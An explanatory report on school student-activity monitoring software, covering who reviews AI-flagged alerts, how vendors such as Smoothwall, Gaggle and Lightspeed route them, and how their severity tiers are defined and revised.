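# Human review of AI-flagged student activity: who reviews the alerts and how severity tiers are set

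## What is student activity monitoring, and where do people come in?

Student activity monitoring software records and analyses what pupils write, search, view or store on school accounts or devices. Schools use it mainly to find signs that a pupil may be suicidal or self-harming, suffering abuse or bullying, or planning violence. An item the software picks out as possibly concerning is called a flag. In some schools, a member of staff reads the flags. In others, an outside company's employees or contractors read them first and pass on only those that seem to need attention. An item that reaches the school as needing attention is called an alert. In some systems, flags become alerts without anyone reading them first.

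Monitoring is nearly universal in American secondary schools. In surveys for *Hand in Hand* (2025), a report by the digital rights non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology, 89% of teachers and 87% of students said their school monitored students' online activity. Only 50% of parents said so, and 25% were not sure. The Center surveyed 806 teachers, 1,030 students and 1,018 parents between June and August 2025. Its definition of monitoring included tools that let teachers watch students' screens live during lessons, so the share of schools with systems that send alerts about risk is probably lower than 89%.

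### What the software scans

Student activity monitoring covers ordinary schoolwork and whatever pupils mix in with it, including documents, emails, chat messages, search terms, web pages and stored files. A company can get access by installing software on each school laptop, adding an extension to the web browser, or getting the school's permission to read its Google or Microsoft accounts directly. Account access has the longest reach because the company can read what a pupil writes in a school account even on a home computer. In the Center's survey, 29% of teachers at monitoring schools said the monitoring covered students' personal devices.

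The simplest systems compare text with a list. *Wanna drive?*, an undated guide from the British online-safety charity South West Grid for Learning (SWGfL), describes libraries of words and phrases sorted into categories such as grooming, radicalisation and profanity. When a pupil types a listed word or phrase, the program on the device usually takes a screenshot and sends it, with the user name and a reference for the machine, to an online console where staff can look at it. Many newer products use machine-learning models instead of the list or alongside it.

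Conversations with AI tools are a recent addition to student activity monitoring. The UK Safer Internet Centre's *Appropriate Monitoring for Schools* (2026), guidance from a partnership of online-safety charities, calls for monitoring systems to log what generative AI tools produce for pupils. The Centre concedes this is difficult because the tools make new content for each user in real time.

### How monitoring differs from web filtering

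Schools often buy monitoring and filtering together, and the two are easy to confuse. A filter stops a page from loading, while monitoring software records what the pupil did and reports it to someone, without blocking anything. The Department for Education's *Filtering and monitoring*, the standard for schools in England, describes filtering as preventative and monitoring as reactive. If a pupil types a despairing note into a blank document, a filter can't help because there is no website to block. Monitoring software can pick up the note, but it helps the pupil only if somebody reads the report and acts.

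In the United States, the Children's Internet Protection Act requires filtering, while districts choose to buy monitoring, usually in the hope of preventing suicide, shootings and cyberbullying. Schools in England must have both filtering and monitoring under the Department for Education's *Keeping children safe in education*, the statutory safeguarding guidance whose 2026 edition came into force on 1 September. They do not have to buy monitoring software, however. The Department expects all staff to watch screens when pupils are using devices in the room, and leaves each school to decide whether its risks call for software as well.

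### The four types in the UK guidance

In *Appropriate Monitoring for Schools*, the UK Safer Internet Centre describes a range of strategies and tells schools to choose among them based on a risk assessment.

Physical monitoring means staff watching pupils use technology. The Centre considers it suitable where risk is low and staff can supervise one to one. Staff can step in as soon as they see a problem and use it to teach, but the method takes a lot of their time and works poorly with larger groups or mobile devices.

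Log review uses records from an internet or filtering provider that show which sites each user visited and what they searched for. They can be hard to understand. The Centre's conditions are that the logs identify individual users, that someone with enough time and specialist knowledge reads them regularly, and that the school acts on any sign of harm in them.

For higher risks, the Centre suggests software that watches for keywords and other indicators across devices, and it distinguishes two kinds of monitoring by who reviews the alerts first. In active monitoring, the system sends alerts to the school's own staff, who sort them. The Centre thinks this works best where the school has enough staff to interpret the volume of alerts and someone with safeguarding expertise is in charge of ranking and acting on them. In managed monitoring, which the Centre calls pro-active, an outside provider's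 staff sort the alerts first and may also help the school respond. This suits schools with many devices, as long as the service agreement meets the school's needs and the provider contacts safeguarding staff immediately about a real threat to health or life.

The Centre adds that schools should find out how much of a pro-active service is automated and what safeguarding capability the provider's teams have. Otherwise, a school could buy a "managed" service and assume that a person reads everything when software is making some of the decisions.

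### Three ways of dividing the work

Where school staff sort everything, the job often falls to one person, and the volume can be very high. SWGfL gives the example of a learning platform used in colleges and sixth forms, which it calls "Pearsons", a name that contains the word "arson". If 30 pupils use the platform for an hour and the software captures the word twice a minute on each machine, the lesson produces 3,600 irrelevant items. The advantage of using school staff is that they know the pupils. A teacher may know that a run of searches about suicide belongs to a class project on wellbeing, which nobody could tell from the searches alone.

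When company staff sort the alerts first, the school sees far fewer items, and somebody may be reading at night or in the holidays. Senso, a British provider, advertises "human-reviewed triage" of this kind. These reviewers vary widely in training and pay, and they do not know the pupils. Another objection, from SWGfL, is that many managed providers keep the rights to the data, so the school loses sight of patterns that are not emergencies. SWGfL gives the example of a primary school where staff noticed a surge of foreign-language captures every Monday morning. They realised that pupils were readjusting after a weekend of speaking another language at home, and moved an English lesson to the start of the week. SWGfL has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells a partly managed service, in which the provider watches for serious items while the school keeps access to everything,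 but it is still reasonable to ask a provider about loss of access.

The remaining arrangement has no human check before the alert goes out. The software scores an item and sends it, with the pupil's name, straight to whoever is on the contact list. Business Insider described a set-up like this in 2021, in which an administrator receives the alert, judges whether it is credible, and decides whether to call the parents or speak to the student. The only person involved is the one who has to respond. The software may be the same as in a school with a dedicated reviewer, but nobody has the training or the time set aside to sort the alerts. According to the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Hidden Harms* (2022), American teachers were generally the ones responding to alerts, and only a small percentage had been trained to do so privately and securely.

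### Who receives the alert

In England, the person who reviews alerts is usually the designated safeguarding lead (DSL), the senior staff member who leads on child protection. Under the Department for Education's standard, the DSL checks the monitoring reports, responds to the concerns they raise, and assures the governors that the system works. A member of the senior leadership team buys the system and oversees the reports, and IT support keeps it running. The Department sets a minimum of weekly reports, plus immediate reports of high-risk incidents. The lawyer Durbridge (2026), in *KCSiE 2026*, notes that a DSL must always be available during school hours in term time. That rule doesn't cover an alert at eleven at night from a school laptop that a student has taken home.

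American schools have no exact equivalent of the DSL. An alert may go to a counsellor, the principal or a school resource officer, who is a police officer stationed at the school. Several people may have authority over the same alert, and they can act in the wrong order. *AI surveillance in schools raises safety and equity concerns* (Ray and Boitey, 2026) describes a 2025 case from Baltimore in which weapon-detection software flagged a student's bag of chips. The school resource officer reviewed the alert and found no threat, but the principal had already called the police, who pointed guns at the 16-year-old and handcuffed him. That system analysed camera images rather than text, but text alerts can go to the same people.

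### What the companies offer

*School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025), published in a JMIR journal, is the most systematic survey of the American market. The researchers found 169 candidate companies by searching a database of public purchasing records and an index of educational technology. They removed companies that did not monitor students' online activity, did not tie alerts to named students, or had closed, which left 14. Between February and June 2024 they saved the text of each company's website, and two coders independently labelled it against a list of 40 features, then settled their disagreements.

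| What the company's website reported | Companies (of 14) |
|---|---|
| AI used to flag student activity | 10 |
| Human team reviewing automated alerts | 6 |
| Round-the-clock monitoring outside school | 12 |
| Company staff on call after hours to support schools | 10 |
| Crisis response by the company's own staff | 2 |

The six companies with a human review team were Bark, Blocksi, GoGuardian, Lightspeed Systems, Linewize and Netsweeper. Gaggle and Netsweeper, the two in the last row, said they contact the police "as needed" after hours. Only Gaggle also offered students a virtual crisis response.

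These findings are based on what companies say about themselves. O'Daffer and colleagues acknowledge that company websites are marketing, and that internal policies and contracts may differ. Relying on websites led the researchers to code Gaggle as having no human review team, although the company uses paid reviewers. The study also gave large and small companies equal weight, so six out of fourteen companies does not mean that a person checks the flags for 43% of pupils.

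The monitoring that companies offer also differs from what schools switch on. Twelve of the fourteen companies advertised monitoring at all hours, but in the Center for Democracy & Technology's 2025 survey, only 39% of teachers at schools with monitoring said it continued outside school hours. *As surveillance grows, student privacy protections lag* (Hurkadli and Stewart, 2026) cites a similar figure of 42% for monitoring that continues off campus. Teachers may not always know when monitoring is on.

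A few providers serve very large numbers of pupils. In *The free school laptop comes home with a spy inside*, the consumer-technology columnist Komando (2026) puts GoGuardian at about 27 million students and Gaggle at about 1,500 school districts. Qoria (2025), the Australian-listed owner of Linewize and the British provider Smoothwall, reported 17 million students worldwide. In July 2026, the American online-safety company Aura (2026) announced that it had completed its purchase of Qoria, with approximately 32,000 school customers. The two companies say the merged group reaches more than 20% of schools in the United States. Senso claims to serve more than 12,000 schools in 30 countries.

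These numbers come from the companies themselves or from second-hand sources, and they cannot be added together because one firm counts students, another districts and another schools. They may also overstate the use of monitoring. Senso, for instance, sells filtering and classroom tools separately from its safeguarding product, so some of its 12,000 schools may not use the monitoring.

### False alarms and missed cases

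Any of these systems can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is an alert that the school investigates and judges to be no concern. A missed case is a pupil at real risk whose activity the software captured but who was never the subject of an alert. False alarms lower precision, the share of alerts that are real concerns, and missed cases lower recall, the share of real concerns that produce an alert.

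Suppose a school's software captures the activity of 10 pupils who are at real risk. It sends 50 alerts, each about a different pupil, and 8 of them are about pupils in that group. The school then adds a reviewer, who holds back 30 of the 50 alerts, including one of those 8. These numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any others.

| | Software alone | With a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
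| Alerts sent to the school | 50 | 20 |
| Real concerns among them | 8 | 7 |
| False alarms | 42 | 13 |
| Missed cases | 2 | 3 |
| Precision | 8 ÷ 50 = 16% | 7 ÷ 20 = 35% |
| Recall | 8 ÷ 10 = 80% | 7 ÷ 10 = 70% |

The reviewer has more than doubled the precision and spared the school 29 false alarms, but the school now misses one more pupil it should have contacted. A reviewer who only removes flags can leave recall unchanged or lower it, but can't raise it.

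Schools can count false alarms much more easily than missed cases. Staff investigate each alert they receive and learn which were false, but a missed case produces no alert, so the school may hear of it only after the pupil comes to harm, if at all. Providers hold more of the evidence, including the flags their reviewers dismissed. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University that has gone to court over school surveillance, complains that data on how frequent and accurate the alerts are usually stays with the companies that sell the systems.

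## How does a flagged message get from the software to the school?

Monitoring companies publish little about how often their alerts are right, but a few describe in some detail how a flagged item reaches the school. The most fully described is Monitor, a managed service that Linewize and Smoothwall sell under their own names, Linewize to American and Australian schools and Smoothwall to British ones. Linewize's *Your Guide to Monitor* explains that the dashboard still carries the Smoothwall brand while the parent company, Qoria, brings its products together.

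A program on the pupil's device captures typed text, and software gives anything risky a category and a level from 1 to 5. If the level is high enough, a reviewer checks the item, corrects the category or level and writes a note. The item then goes to the school's dashboard, and the school also gets an email or phone call about more serious items.

### Capturing the text

According to Smoothwall's *What is Monitor?*, the program starts a capture when a pupil begins typing and ends it when the pupil presses Enter or stops, for example because a new page loads. The capture includes words the pupil deleted. It also includes messages that an app later encrypts, because the program records them on the device first.

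One search can produce several captures. Smoothwall gives the example of a student who types "I want to hurt myself" into a search engine and then adds the word "lyrics". The student seems to be in danger in the first capture but looking for a song in the second.

Monitor does not capture text on banking, financial and government websites it recognises, or in fields formatted like a login or password. Elsewhere, it detects text that looks like personal data and hides it from reviewers. A reviewer who thinks the hidden words matter can escalate the item so that an authorised manager can read them.

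The software takes a screenshot only when the text reaches a certain level of risk, so some captures contain only text. The pupil may also have moved on by the time the software takes the screenshot. Smoothwall's release notes, *Schedule management moves to Monitor (September 2026)* (2026), list a March 2026 update for Windows that shortened this delay to capture the screen before the pupil switches tabs.

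### The first rating and the review threshold

Monitor processes millions of captures a day, most of them innocent, according to Linewize's *What We've Learned (and Upgraded) in Student Safeguarding This Year*. Because no team could read them all, the software rates them first, and a person reads a capture only if its rating reaches the review threshold for its category.

| Category | A reviewer reads it from | Queue | Default email, primary school | Default email, secondary school |
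|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable person (includes suicide and self-harm) | Level 1 | Faster | Level 2 | Level 3 |
| Grooming | Level 1 | Faster | Level 2 | Level 3 |
| Terrorism or extremism | Level 1 | Faster | Level 3 | Level 4 |
| Violence | Level 2 | Faster | Level 3 | Level 3 |
| Bullying | Level 2 | Slower | Level 3 | Level 3 |
| Sexual content | Level 3 (level 2 until February 2026) | Slower | Level 3 | Level 4 |
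| Offensive user | Level 3 | Slower | Level 3 | Level 5 |
| Oversharer (gives away personal details) | Level 3 | Slower | Level 3 | Level 4 |
| General risk | Not stated | Slower | Level 1 | Level 1 |

The email columns come from Linewize's guide, and schools can change them. The meaning of each level depends on the category. Smoothwall's age-group settings also change the alert thresholds, so the same sentence may be routed differently in primary and secondary schools.

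Accounts conflict on what happens to items below the review threshold. In one, the software stores the text as possible context for a later item, and the school does not see it. Linewize (2026), in a brochure for its Australian business, says low-level alerts go to the dashboard, with context and screenshots, for staff to look at when they next log in.

Some of the difference may come from changes to the product. Smoothwall says that since 19 February 2026, sexual content at level 2 and offensive language at levels 1 and 2 have gone straight to the dashboard, without a reviewer, a screenshot or a comment. The company said this would let its reviewers concentrate on serious risks. A school paying for human review now has some items in its dashboard that no human has reviewed, and a missing comment suggests which ones they are.

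### Two queues

Items that reach the threshold join one of two queues, depending on their category. Alerts for vulnerable person, terrorism or extremism, grooming and violence typically go out under 90 seconds after capture, but can take about 15 minutes when the queue is long. Alerts in the other five categories typically take under 5 minutes, but can take up to about 60. These are the company's own figures, and they don't show how many items take longer than the typical times.

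The faster queue holds the categories that carry a risk of physical harm. This is sensible, but it depends on the software choosing the right category. Suppose a boy who has been called names for months tells his bullies that he can't go on. A reviewer will probably open the message within a minute and a half if the software files it under "vulnerable person", but it could wait an hour if the software files it under "bullying" because of the insults around it.

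### What the reviewer does

The reviewer reads the captured text and whatever the pupil typed in the previous six hours. The reviewer changes the category or level if necessary, then writes a short message explaining why the item is a concern. School staff see that message in the dashboard beside the level, category and time.

It is less clear whether a reviewer can discard an item. According to some of the company's help material for schools, every reviewed item goes to the school at the level the reviewer chose. But Smoothwall's *Human-Moderated Digital Monitoring* (2025), a factsheet for British schools, states that reviewers can also mark an item as a false positive and remove it from the system. This matters because school staff can still find an item that a reviewer has lowered to level 1 and overrule the reviewer, but they can't do so if they never see the item.

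The school may also have more context than the reviewer did. The dashboard shows staff the pupil's captures for up to six hours before and after the flagged item. A reviewer who decides within 90 seconds sees almost nothing of what the pupil did next, but a DSL who opens the alert the next morning can see whether the pupil went on to finish an essay or write something worse.

### When a message is serious only in context

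The software bases its first rating on the single capture that triggered it, and that rating decides whether a person reviews the alert. Only the reviewer weighs the capture against the previous six hours, so an alert that never reaches a reviewer is never checked against that context.

Consider an invented example. A girl types four messages about a classmate into a group chat on her school laptop.

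| Time | Message | Software's rating |
|---|---|---|
| 12:40 | "don't save her a seat" | No risk |
| 13:55 | "if she joins the chat everyone leave" | Bullying, level 1 |
| 15:10 | "she'll get the hint by friday lol" | No risk |
| 15:30 | "nobody even likes her" | Bullying, level 1 |

Nobody reads the four messages, because none reached level 2 alone, and they stay in storage. A person reading all four would probably recognise a plan to shut one girl out, and might call it level 3, which is enough for an email under the default settings. If the girl types an open insult at 16:00 that the software rates at level 2, a reviewer will open it, find the four earlier messages and perhaps raise the level.

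A threshold of level 1 makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. "You can have my guitar, I won't need it" could come from a pupil who is moving abroad or from one who is thinking of suicide. A reviewer will look at the sentence if the software finds any risk in it and files it under vulnerable person. But if the software finds no risk, the sentence gets no level, so even a low threshold won't send it to a reviewer.

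A later message can change the meaning of earlier ones. Klein (2026), in *Real-Time Data Shows Exactly How Students Use AI on School Technology*, reports on data from Securly, an American filtering and monitoring company. In one case, a student made a quick series of factual searches, some of which could have passed for biology homework, and then asked an AI tool about suicide. Securly identified the student to the district. The last question was explicit enough to be understood without the searches, so the case does not show what would have happened if the student had stopped before asking it.

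The software may take more account of a pupil's history than the example of the four messages suggests. Smoothwall says Monitor adapts its alerts over time to distinguish pupils who repeatedly do risky things from those with a single incident, and Linewize says the 1-to-5 rating takes account of how often a behaviour occurs. If so, two level 1 messages about the same girl might together be treated as more serious than either would be alone. Neither company explains how much weight the history carries or how far back it goes.

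The software also gets less feedback from reviewers on items below the threshold. Smoothwall trains the software on anonymised data from alerts its reviewers have checked, so it can learn from the correction when a reviewer lowers an overrated item. An underrated item that nobody opens produces no correction unless the company separately checks a sample of what it normally leaves unread, which Smoothwall does not mention doing. Above the threshold, a reviewer who raises an item's level can prompt a telephone call about something that would otherwise have stayed in a dashboard.

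### Dashboard, email or telephone

After review, the item goes into the dashboard. The school's alerting profile determines whether any staff also get an email. It sets which staff are alerted about which pupils, in which categories and from what severity level. A school can use one profile for everyone or send, say, a head of year only the alerts about that year group.

Under the default settings, a school may not notice an alert that a reviewer has read. If a reviewer leaves a vulnerable person item at level 2, someone at a primary school on the default profile gets an email, but no one at a secondary school does, because emails there begin at level 3. Staff might not see the item when they log in either, since the events list Smoothwall describes shows only level 3 and above until the user changes the filter. Linewize has since rebuilt the interface so that it opens on the alerts, with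 the most urgent first, but this still puts a level 2 item towards the bottom.

Telephone calls are for the most serious items, but a level 5 rating does not guarantee one. Smoothwall requires its reviewers to call about items that include a direct statement of suicidal intent, self-harm in progress, a threat of violence or evidence of abuse. Some of these need not be life-threatening. Reviewers decide case by case whether to call about other items.

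### How other services arrange the work

Gaggle has two people review a flagged item before it alerts the school. Its algorithm scans what students search for or write and sends a screenshot to reviewers when it detects possible signs of bullying, self-harm, suicide or violence (Fortune, 2025). According to Gaggle's *Student Trust and Privacy Center*, the first reviewer reads the surrounding text and decides whether the item is a false positive. If the item suggests a mental health problem, a threat or harm to a student, it goes to a second reviewer, who examines it more carefully, chooses the category and decides how severe and urgent it is. Gaggle emails the school about concerns that are not urgent and telephones about immediate threats.

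A person sets the severity in Gaggle's system, whereas in Monitor a person corrects the level that the software has set. Gaggle's second reviewer can catch an exaggerated alert but not a wrongly dismissed one, because items that the first reviewer rejects do not go to the second. On the route Gaggle describes, the school hears only about items that its reviewers have passed. After 30 days, Gaggle deletes material it has not classified as an incident, which leaves little time to discover a wrong dismissal. Monitor keeps its captures for 15 months.

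*Lightspeed Alert*, from the American company Lightspeed Systems, describes software of the same name that automatically emails alerts to the school's designated staff and sends them at the same time to the company's reviewers, called safety specialists. If a specialist thinks the risk is high, the school gets a second email with a written summary. If the threat is imminent, the specialist also telephones the school.

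School staff therefore see items before anyone has reviewed them, including all the software's false alarms. However, a specialist who misjudges an item can't stop the alert. The school misses a telephone call or a summary but still receives the automatic email. Gaggle makes the opposite trade-off, giving schools fewer false alarms but making them depend more on the reviewers being right.

Schools that use Lightspeed can either put its automatic emails on hold or switch off human review. With the emails on hold, specialists still review every alert but contact the school only about high and imminent risks. With human review off, the school still gets the automatic emails. Two districts with the same product may therefore handle alerts very differently.

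Whether Blocksi provides human review depends on which account the school pays for. With the standard student-safety account, school staff receive the software's flags unreviewed and have to confirm or reject each one. The premium account adds reviewers at all hours. On the screen that lists the flags, Blocksi warns users that AI can misjudge risk in context. O'Daffer and colleagues counted Blocksi among the six companies with a human review team, but schools with the standard account don't get that team's review.

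### Sexual images of children

Sexual images of children are handled differently, because a company that passed one on to a school could itself be breaking the law. When a Smoothwall reviewer finds such an image in a capture, they delete it immediately instead of including it in the alert. According to the company's March 2026 response to the provider checklist for *Appropriate Monitoring for Schools*, it keeps a log of the deletion for investigators and notes in the alert that there was an image. A pupil viewing child sexual abuse images is also one of the cases in which reviewers must telephone the school.

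If the image came from the internet, Smoothwall reports it to the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such material, and to the International Centre for Missing and Exploited Children. For American customers, the report goes to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives these reports in the United States. The reports describe the image and give its location, such as a website or an email, but leave out the image itself and anything that identifies the pupil.

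Gaggle also registers these images with NCMEC, as federal law requires. It tells the district's emergency contacts that the images exist but does not send them the images.

Abuse images are harder to find than text. The usual way to recognise known ones is hashing, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with a list of fingerprints. Smoothwall says hashing doesn't work on most of what Monitor collects, because a screenshot of a browser window differs too much from the original file to match. It therefore relies on its reviewers noticing an image, or on schools choosing to use Cloud Scan, which checks pictures stored in their online accounts. Gaggle scans pictures embedded in documents or attached to messages.

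### Why an item may never arrive

An alert can fail to arrive because the software captured nothing, nobody at the company passed the item on, or the message to the school was lost or misdirected.

The most common limit on what the software captures is the device a pupil uses. If it is a personal phone or a home computer without the software, there is usually nothing to send. The exception is activity in school accounts. Gaggle says that it does not monitor personal devices, but Fortune reports that its scanning applies whenever a student logs into a school account on one. Smoothwall says that Monitor covers a personal device when a student signs into a school Chrome account on it. Since March 2026, schools have been able to stop Smoothwall's Chrome extension from running on devices they do not manage, so coverage at home now also depends on the school's settings.

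Monitor also depends on typing. It can't inspect speech or dictated text, and a pupil who reaches a worrying page through a suggested search may not have typed anything alarming. In that case, a school that also has a web filter may get a warning about the page from the filter but not from Monitor.

If a device is offline, the program keeps capturing text and uploads it when the device reconnects. Linewize advertises this offline capture as "ensuring nothing is missed", but delaying an urgent message can matter as much as losing it. If a pupil writes something on Friday night and the laptop next connects on Monday morning, the 90-second queue starts on Monday.

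Pausing the service is more drastic. Smoothwall's *Reminders before scheduling to pause Monitor* warns that a pause stops all captures, review, emails and calls, even for what would have been level 5. No one can recover the text later. Schools sometimes pause monitoring at night or in the holidays because no one is available to respond, but serious items may be more frequent at those times. Linewize's *Considerations and Best Practices* reports that some American districts typically have more alerts at levels 3 to 5 outside school hours.

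How easily a school can pause Monitor has varied. In its March 2026 checklist response, Smoothwall called scheduling a hidden feature that a school had to request and the company had to approve. Linewize's 2026 brochure promotes scheduling as "flexible monitoring", with round-the-clock coverage as an extension for boarders or pupils of concern. In September 2026, Smoothwall moved the controls into Monitor's settings, where users with the right administrator role can create and edit schedules.

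If the software captured the text but the school got no alert, the software probably rated the item too low for review or a reviewer dismissed it. Either counts as a missed case here if the pupil was at real risk. The captured text is still available as evidence, and a school can ask Linewize for everything Monitor captured from a pupil over a given period. It should receive this within about an hour in an emergency or one business day otherwise. However, this helps only if something else has already made the school worried about the pupil.

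Finally, the school may miss an alert that the company has sent. The email may go to a spam folder, or a phone may block the provider's number as a nuisance caller. Schools can raise the level at which emails begin, and Linewize recommends considering this when staff get too many that need no immediate action. Staff with the restricted "Limited Safeguarding Contact" role need a separate profile, because they receive no email alerts if the school adds them only to the default one. A school that does not know this may overestimate how many people are receiving alerts.

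### Conversations with chatbots

Students' conversations with AI chatbots are adding to the number of items companies have to sort. Klein reports that Securly's software flagged 2% of students' interactions with AI as potentially unsafe, compared with 0.4% of their internet searches. The company analysed nearly 1.2 million AI interactions in more than 1,300 districts between 1 December 2025 and 20 February 2026, so the 2% came to about 24,000. That is about 300 a day for the company, but only around 18 per district over the twelve weeks.

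Securly's chief executive, Tammy Wincup, said it was too early to explain the fivefold difference, and pointed out that the company had spent years refining its detection for searches while its work on AI conversations was new. Some of the 24,000 may therefore be false alarms that a more mature system would not raise, so the difference does not prove that pupils are five times as likely to be in danger when they use a chatbot. Others were plainly serious, including one in which a student asked a chatbot to help write an email telling their mother about suicidal thoughts.

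A search is usually a few words, while a pupil may send a chatbot twenty messages in an evening. In a system like Monitor, each message produces its own capture because it ends with the Enter key. This means more text to rate, and more for a reviewer to read when looking back over the six hours before an item. A conversation can also become worrying gradually, without any single message reaching the threshold.

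Smoothwall told the UK Safer Internet Centre in March 2026 that it had seen "a significant rise in risk signals" from chatbots. It said it had changed its detection and review processes to cope, and had given reviewers more training to recognise dangerous uses of AI. Three weeks earlier, it had stopped sending low-level sexual content and offensive language to reviewers. The company has not said that chatbots were the reason for that change, but both announcements describe reviewers under pressure to choose what they read.

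Other decisions have also increased the number of alerts. Linewize said that more than 20 new reviewers had joined over the school year, and that any rise in low-level alerts was intentional because it wanted schools to have earlier warning. It also revised the software to always raise an alert about violent topics such as school shootings, even when the pupil seems to be joking. Schools will therefore receive more alerts about jokes, but Linewize reasons that young people sometimes use humour to hide real intent or distress.

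Monitoring companies have a commercial interest in stressing the danger. Bloomberg Law's *Monitoring Students’ AI Chats Is a Booming Business* (2025) reports that several warned schools about deadly risks from chatbots while selling tools to detect them. According to Lightspeed figures that Gizmodo's *Monitoring Students’ Chatbot Conversations Is Big Business Now* repeats from Bloomberg's reporting, Character.ai, a service for talking to invented characters, accounted for 45.9% of the conversations Lightspeed flagged as problematic, and ChatGPT accounted for 37%. A school can't tell from these shares which service is riskier without knowing how much students used each one.

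## How are severity tiers defined, and who sets them?

Each monitoring company writes its own severity scale. The scales differ in the number of tiers and in what moves an item up a tier, so a message that leads to a phone call under one scale may lead only to an email under another.

### Three published scales

| | Smoothwall Monitor | Gaggle | Lightspeed Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers, from lowest to highest | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Violation, questionable content, possible student situation | Low, medium, high, imminent |
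| What the company defines | Each level, separately for each category | Each tier, separately for each category | The imminent tier |
| Example of the top tier | A pupil at imminent risk of harm | An imminent suicide plan | A threat that is about to happen |
| How the school hears | Dashboard, with emails from a level the school can choose and calls about the most serious items | Email about questionable content, call about a possible student situation | Email, with calls about imminent threats |

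The same Smoothwall severity level can mean very different things in different categories. On one version of the scale for offensive users, level 3 covers strong swearing without personal abuse. In *School violence risk levels*, level 3 covers a pupil who has looked for details of other school shootings without a clear academic or benign reason. A school that sorts alerts by level alone will group these two cases together.

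Gaggle's tiers depend mainly on whether harm is imminent. In an undated rubric, Gaggle classes suicidal thoughts and past struggles with suicide as "questionable content" if there is no evidence of an imminent threat, and an imminent suicide plan as a "possible student situation." The rubric divides threats of violence the same way.

An item's subject also limits which tier a reviewer can assign. Reviewers can't rate swearing higher than a violation. The student gets an emailed warning for each violation, and administrators get a copy only after several warnings. An item about suicide can't be a violation, so the reviewer must either pass it as appropriate schoolwork or report it to the school. If an item fits several categories, Gaggle applies the strongest response, and it tells reviewers to err on the side of caution when they are unsure.

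Lightspeed Systems describes imminent threats as "about to happen" and lists four qualifiers: access to a weapon, a plan in place, specific details, and goodbye letters or similar content. It does not explain how many of these an item needs to count as imminent, or how it separates the low, medium and high tiers. The distinction between imminent and the other tiers matters most to the school because only imminent threats lead to a telephone call, according to Lightspeed Systems' *Will the Safety Specialists call for every alert?*

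Some companies do not rate each alert in this way. GoGuardian's Beacon, which looks for signs of suicide and self-harm, sends alerts with no risk level. A counsellor or administrator at the school can choose to mark an alert as no, low, medium or high risk, according to GoGuardian's *Risk Levels*. Securly's Aware rates the student instead of the message. Every student starts at "All Clear", and the software changes the rating according to how serious the flagged activities are and how often they occur.

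### What raises an item on Smoothwall's scale

Smoothwall's levels are easiest to follow in General Risk, the category for anything worrying that doesn't fit elsewhere. An older help page, *General Risk Levels*, defines level 1 as content that poses no risk on its own but might become relevant later. Level 2 is a low risk that staff can largely ignore unless it escalates, and level 3 is a mild risk that may become more serious. Level 4 may need attention within a few days, and level 5 needs it immediately.

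The vulnerable person category requires more judgement. An older definition, in Smoothwall's *About risk categories*, covers people who make credible threats of suicide or self-harm or engage in suicidal talk. It also covers people who appear to be at current risk of abuse, severely distressed or suffering from an untreated eating disorder. A later version from Smoothwall adds drugs, alcohol and dangerous online challenges, and describes levels 1, 2 and 5 as follows:

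- Level 1: the pupil has made a mildly negative remark about themselves, such as "I hate the way I look".
- Level 2: the pupil has recently written about hating life or feeling low or depressed, without credible talk of being suicidal.
- Level 5: the pupil admits to or discusses being at imminent risk of harm and needs immediate intervention.

Levels 3 and 4 cover cases between low mood and imminent danger. Credible suicidal talk puts a pupil above level 2, but the reviewer has to decide what is credible. Most reviewers would probably read "This homework makes me want to die" as a complaint about homework, but they might take it more seriously if the same pupil had spent the evening writing about being a burden to everyone.

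Smoothwall's Level 5 depends more on how soon the harm may happen than on what kind it is. It includes self-harm, drug or alcohol use, and harm by another person.

Repetition also matters for violence. The table summarises the main entries in an older Smoothwall scale, *Bullying and Violence Risk Levels*, and in two later versions, one from the company's British help pages and one from its American ones.

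| Level | Older scale (bullying and violence) | Later British version (violence) | Later American version (violence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One mildly abusive comment | Research on weapons | Research on weapons |
| 2 | One seriously abusive comment, or research once on weapons that cause damage | Research once on the damage weapons cause | Research on the damage weapons cause |
| 3 | One hateful statement, or weapons research several times | The same research several times | Searches for gore |
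| 4 | One physical threat | One physical threat | One physical threat |
| 5 | Several physical threats, or credible threats involving weapons | Several physical threats, or frequent threats involving weapons | As in the British version, plus comments about committing a school shooting |

A single physical threat is level 4 in all three versions, and several are level 5. On the older scale, repetition could also raise the level of much milder behaviour. Several mildly abusive comments were level 2, several instances of level 2 behaviour were level 3, and frequent lower-level behaviour was level 4, so a pupil could reach level 4 without threatening anyone. The later British version has a similar rule for frequent lower-level items.

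Smoothwall counts repeated behaviour over "recent history", but none of the three versions defines that period. The period matters because a reviewer reads only what the pupil typed in the previous six hours. If a pupil made a threat last Tuesday and makes another today, the reviewer sees only today's unless the system highlights the earlier one.

### What a revised scale does to comparisons

Smoothwall has since split the vulnerable person category for American schools. The American edition of its *Risk Categories* has one scale for suicide, mental health and abuse and another for substances and risky behaviours. It also separates threats to the school community from other violent content. The British edition still includes older categories such as Offensive User and Oversharer.

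Suppose a school had 40 vulnerable person alerts last year, 12 of them about drugs or alcohol. This year its pupils behave in exactly the same way, but the 12 drug and alcohol alerts go into the new substances category, leaving 28 for suicide, mental health and abuse. A school that keeps a running total could compare the 28 with last year's 40 and wrongly conclude that these problems had fallen by 30%.

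Changes in wording can also affect the counts within a category. The older bullying and violence scale put credible threats involving weapons at level 5, but later versions require the threats to be frequent. A reviewer who follows the later wording might leave a single credible threat at level 4, and the school would then record fewer level 5 items without being any safer.

The newer American scale for school violence may also lower the rating of some jokes. A casual, insensitive joke about school safety is now level 1, whereas the earlier American version put comments about committing a school shooting at level 5, with no exception for jokes. The practical effect depends on what a reviewer accepts as a joke.

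Differences between the British and American versions also make it hard to compare schools in the two countries. One mild swear word is level 1 on the American version of the offensive user scale, but Smoothwall says it is unlikely to raise a level 1 alert on the British version. An American school could therefore show far more low-level swearing simply because its scale includes it.

Schools may also struggle to find out when a definition changed. Smoothwall's release notes from December 2024 to September 2026 include a fix for a missing tooltip but do not mention the new categories. A school that wants to compare alerts from different years should save a dated copy of the definitions or have someone re-rate a sample of old alerts under the new ones.

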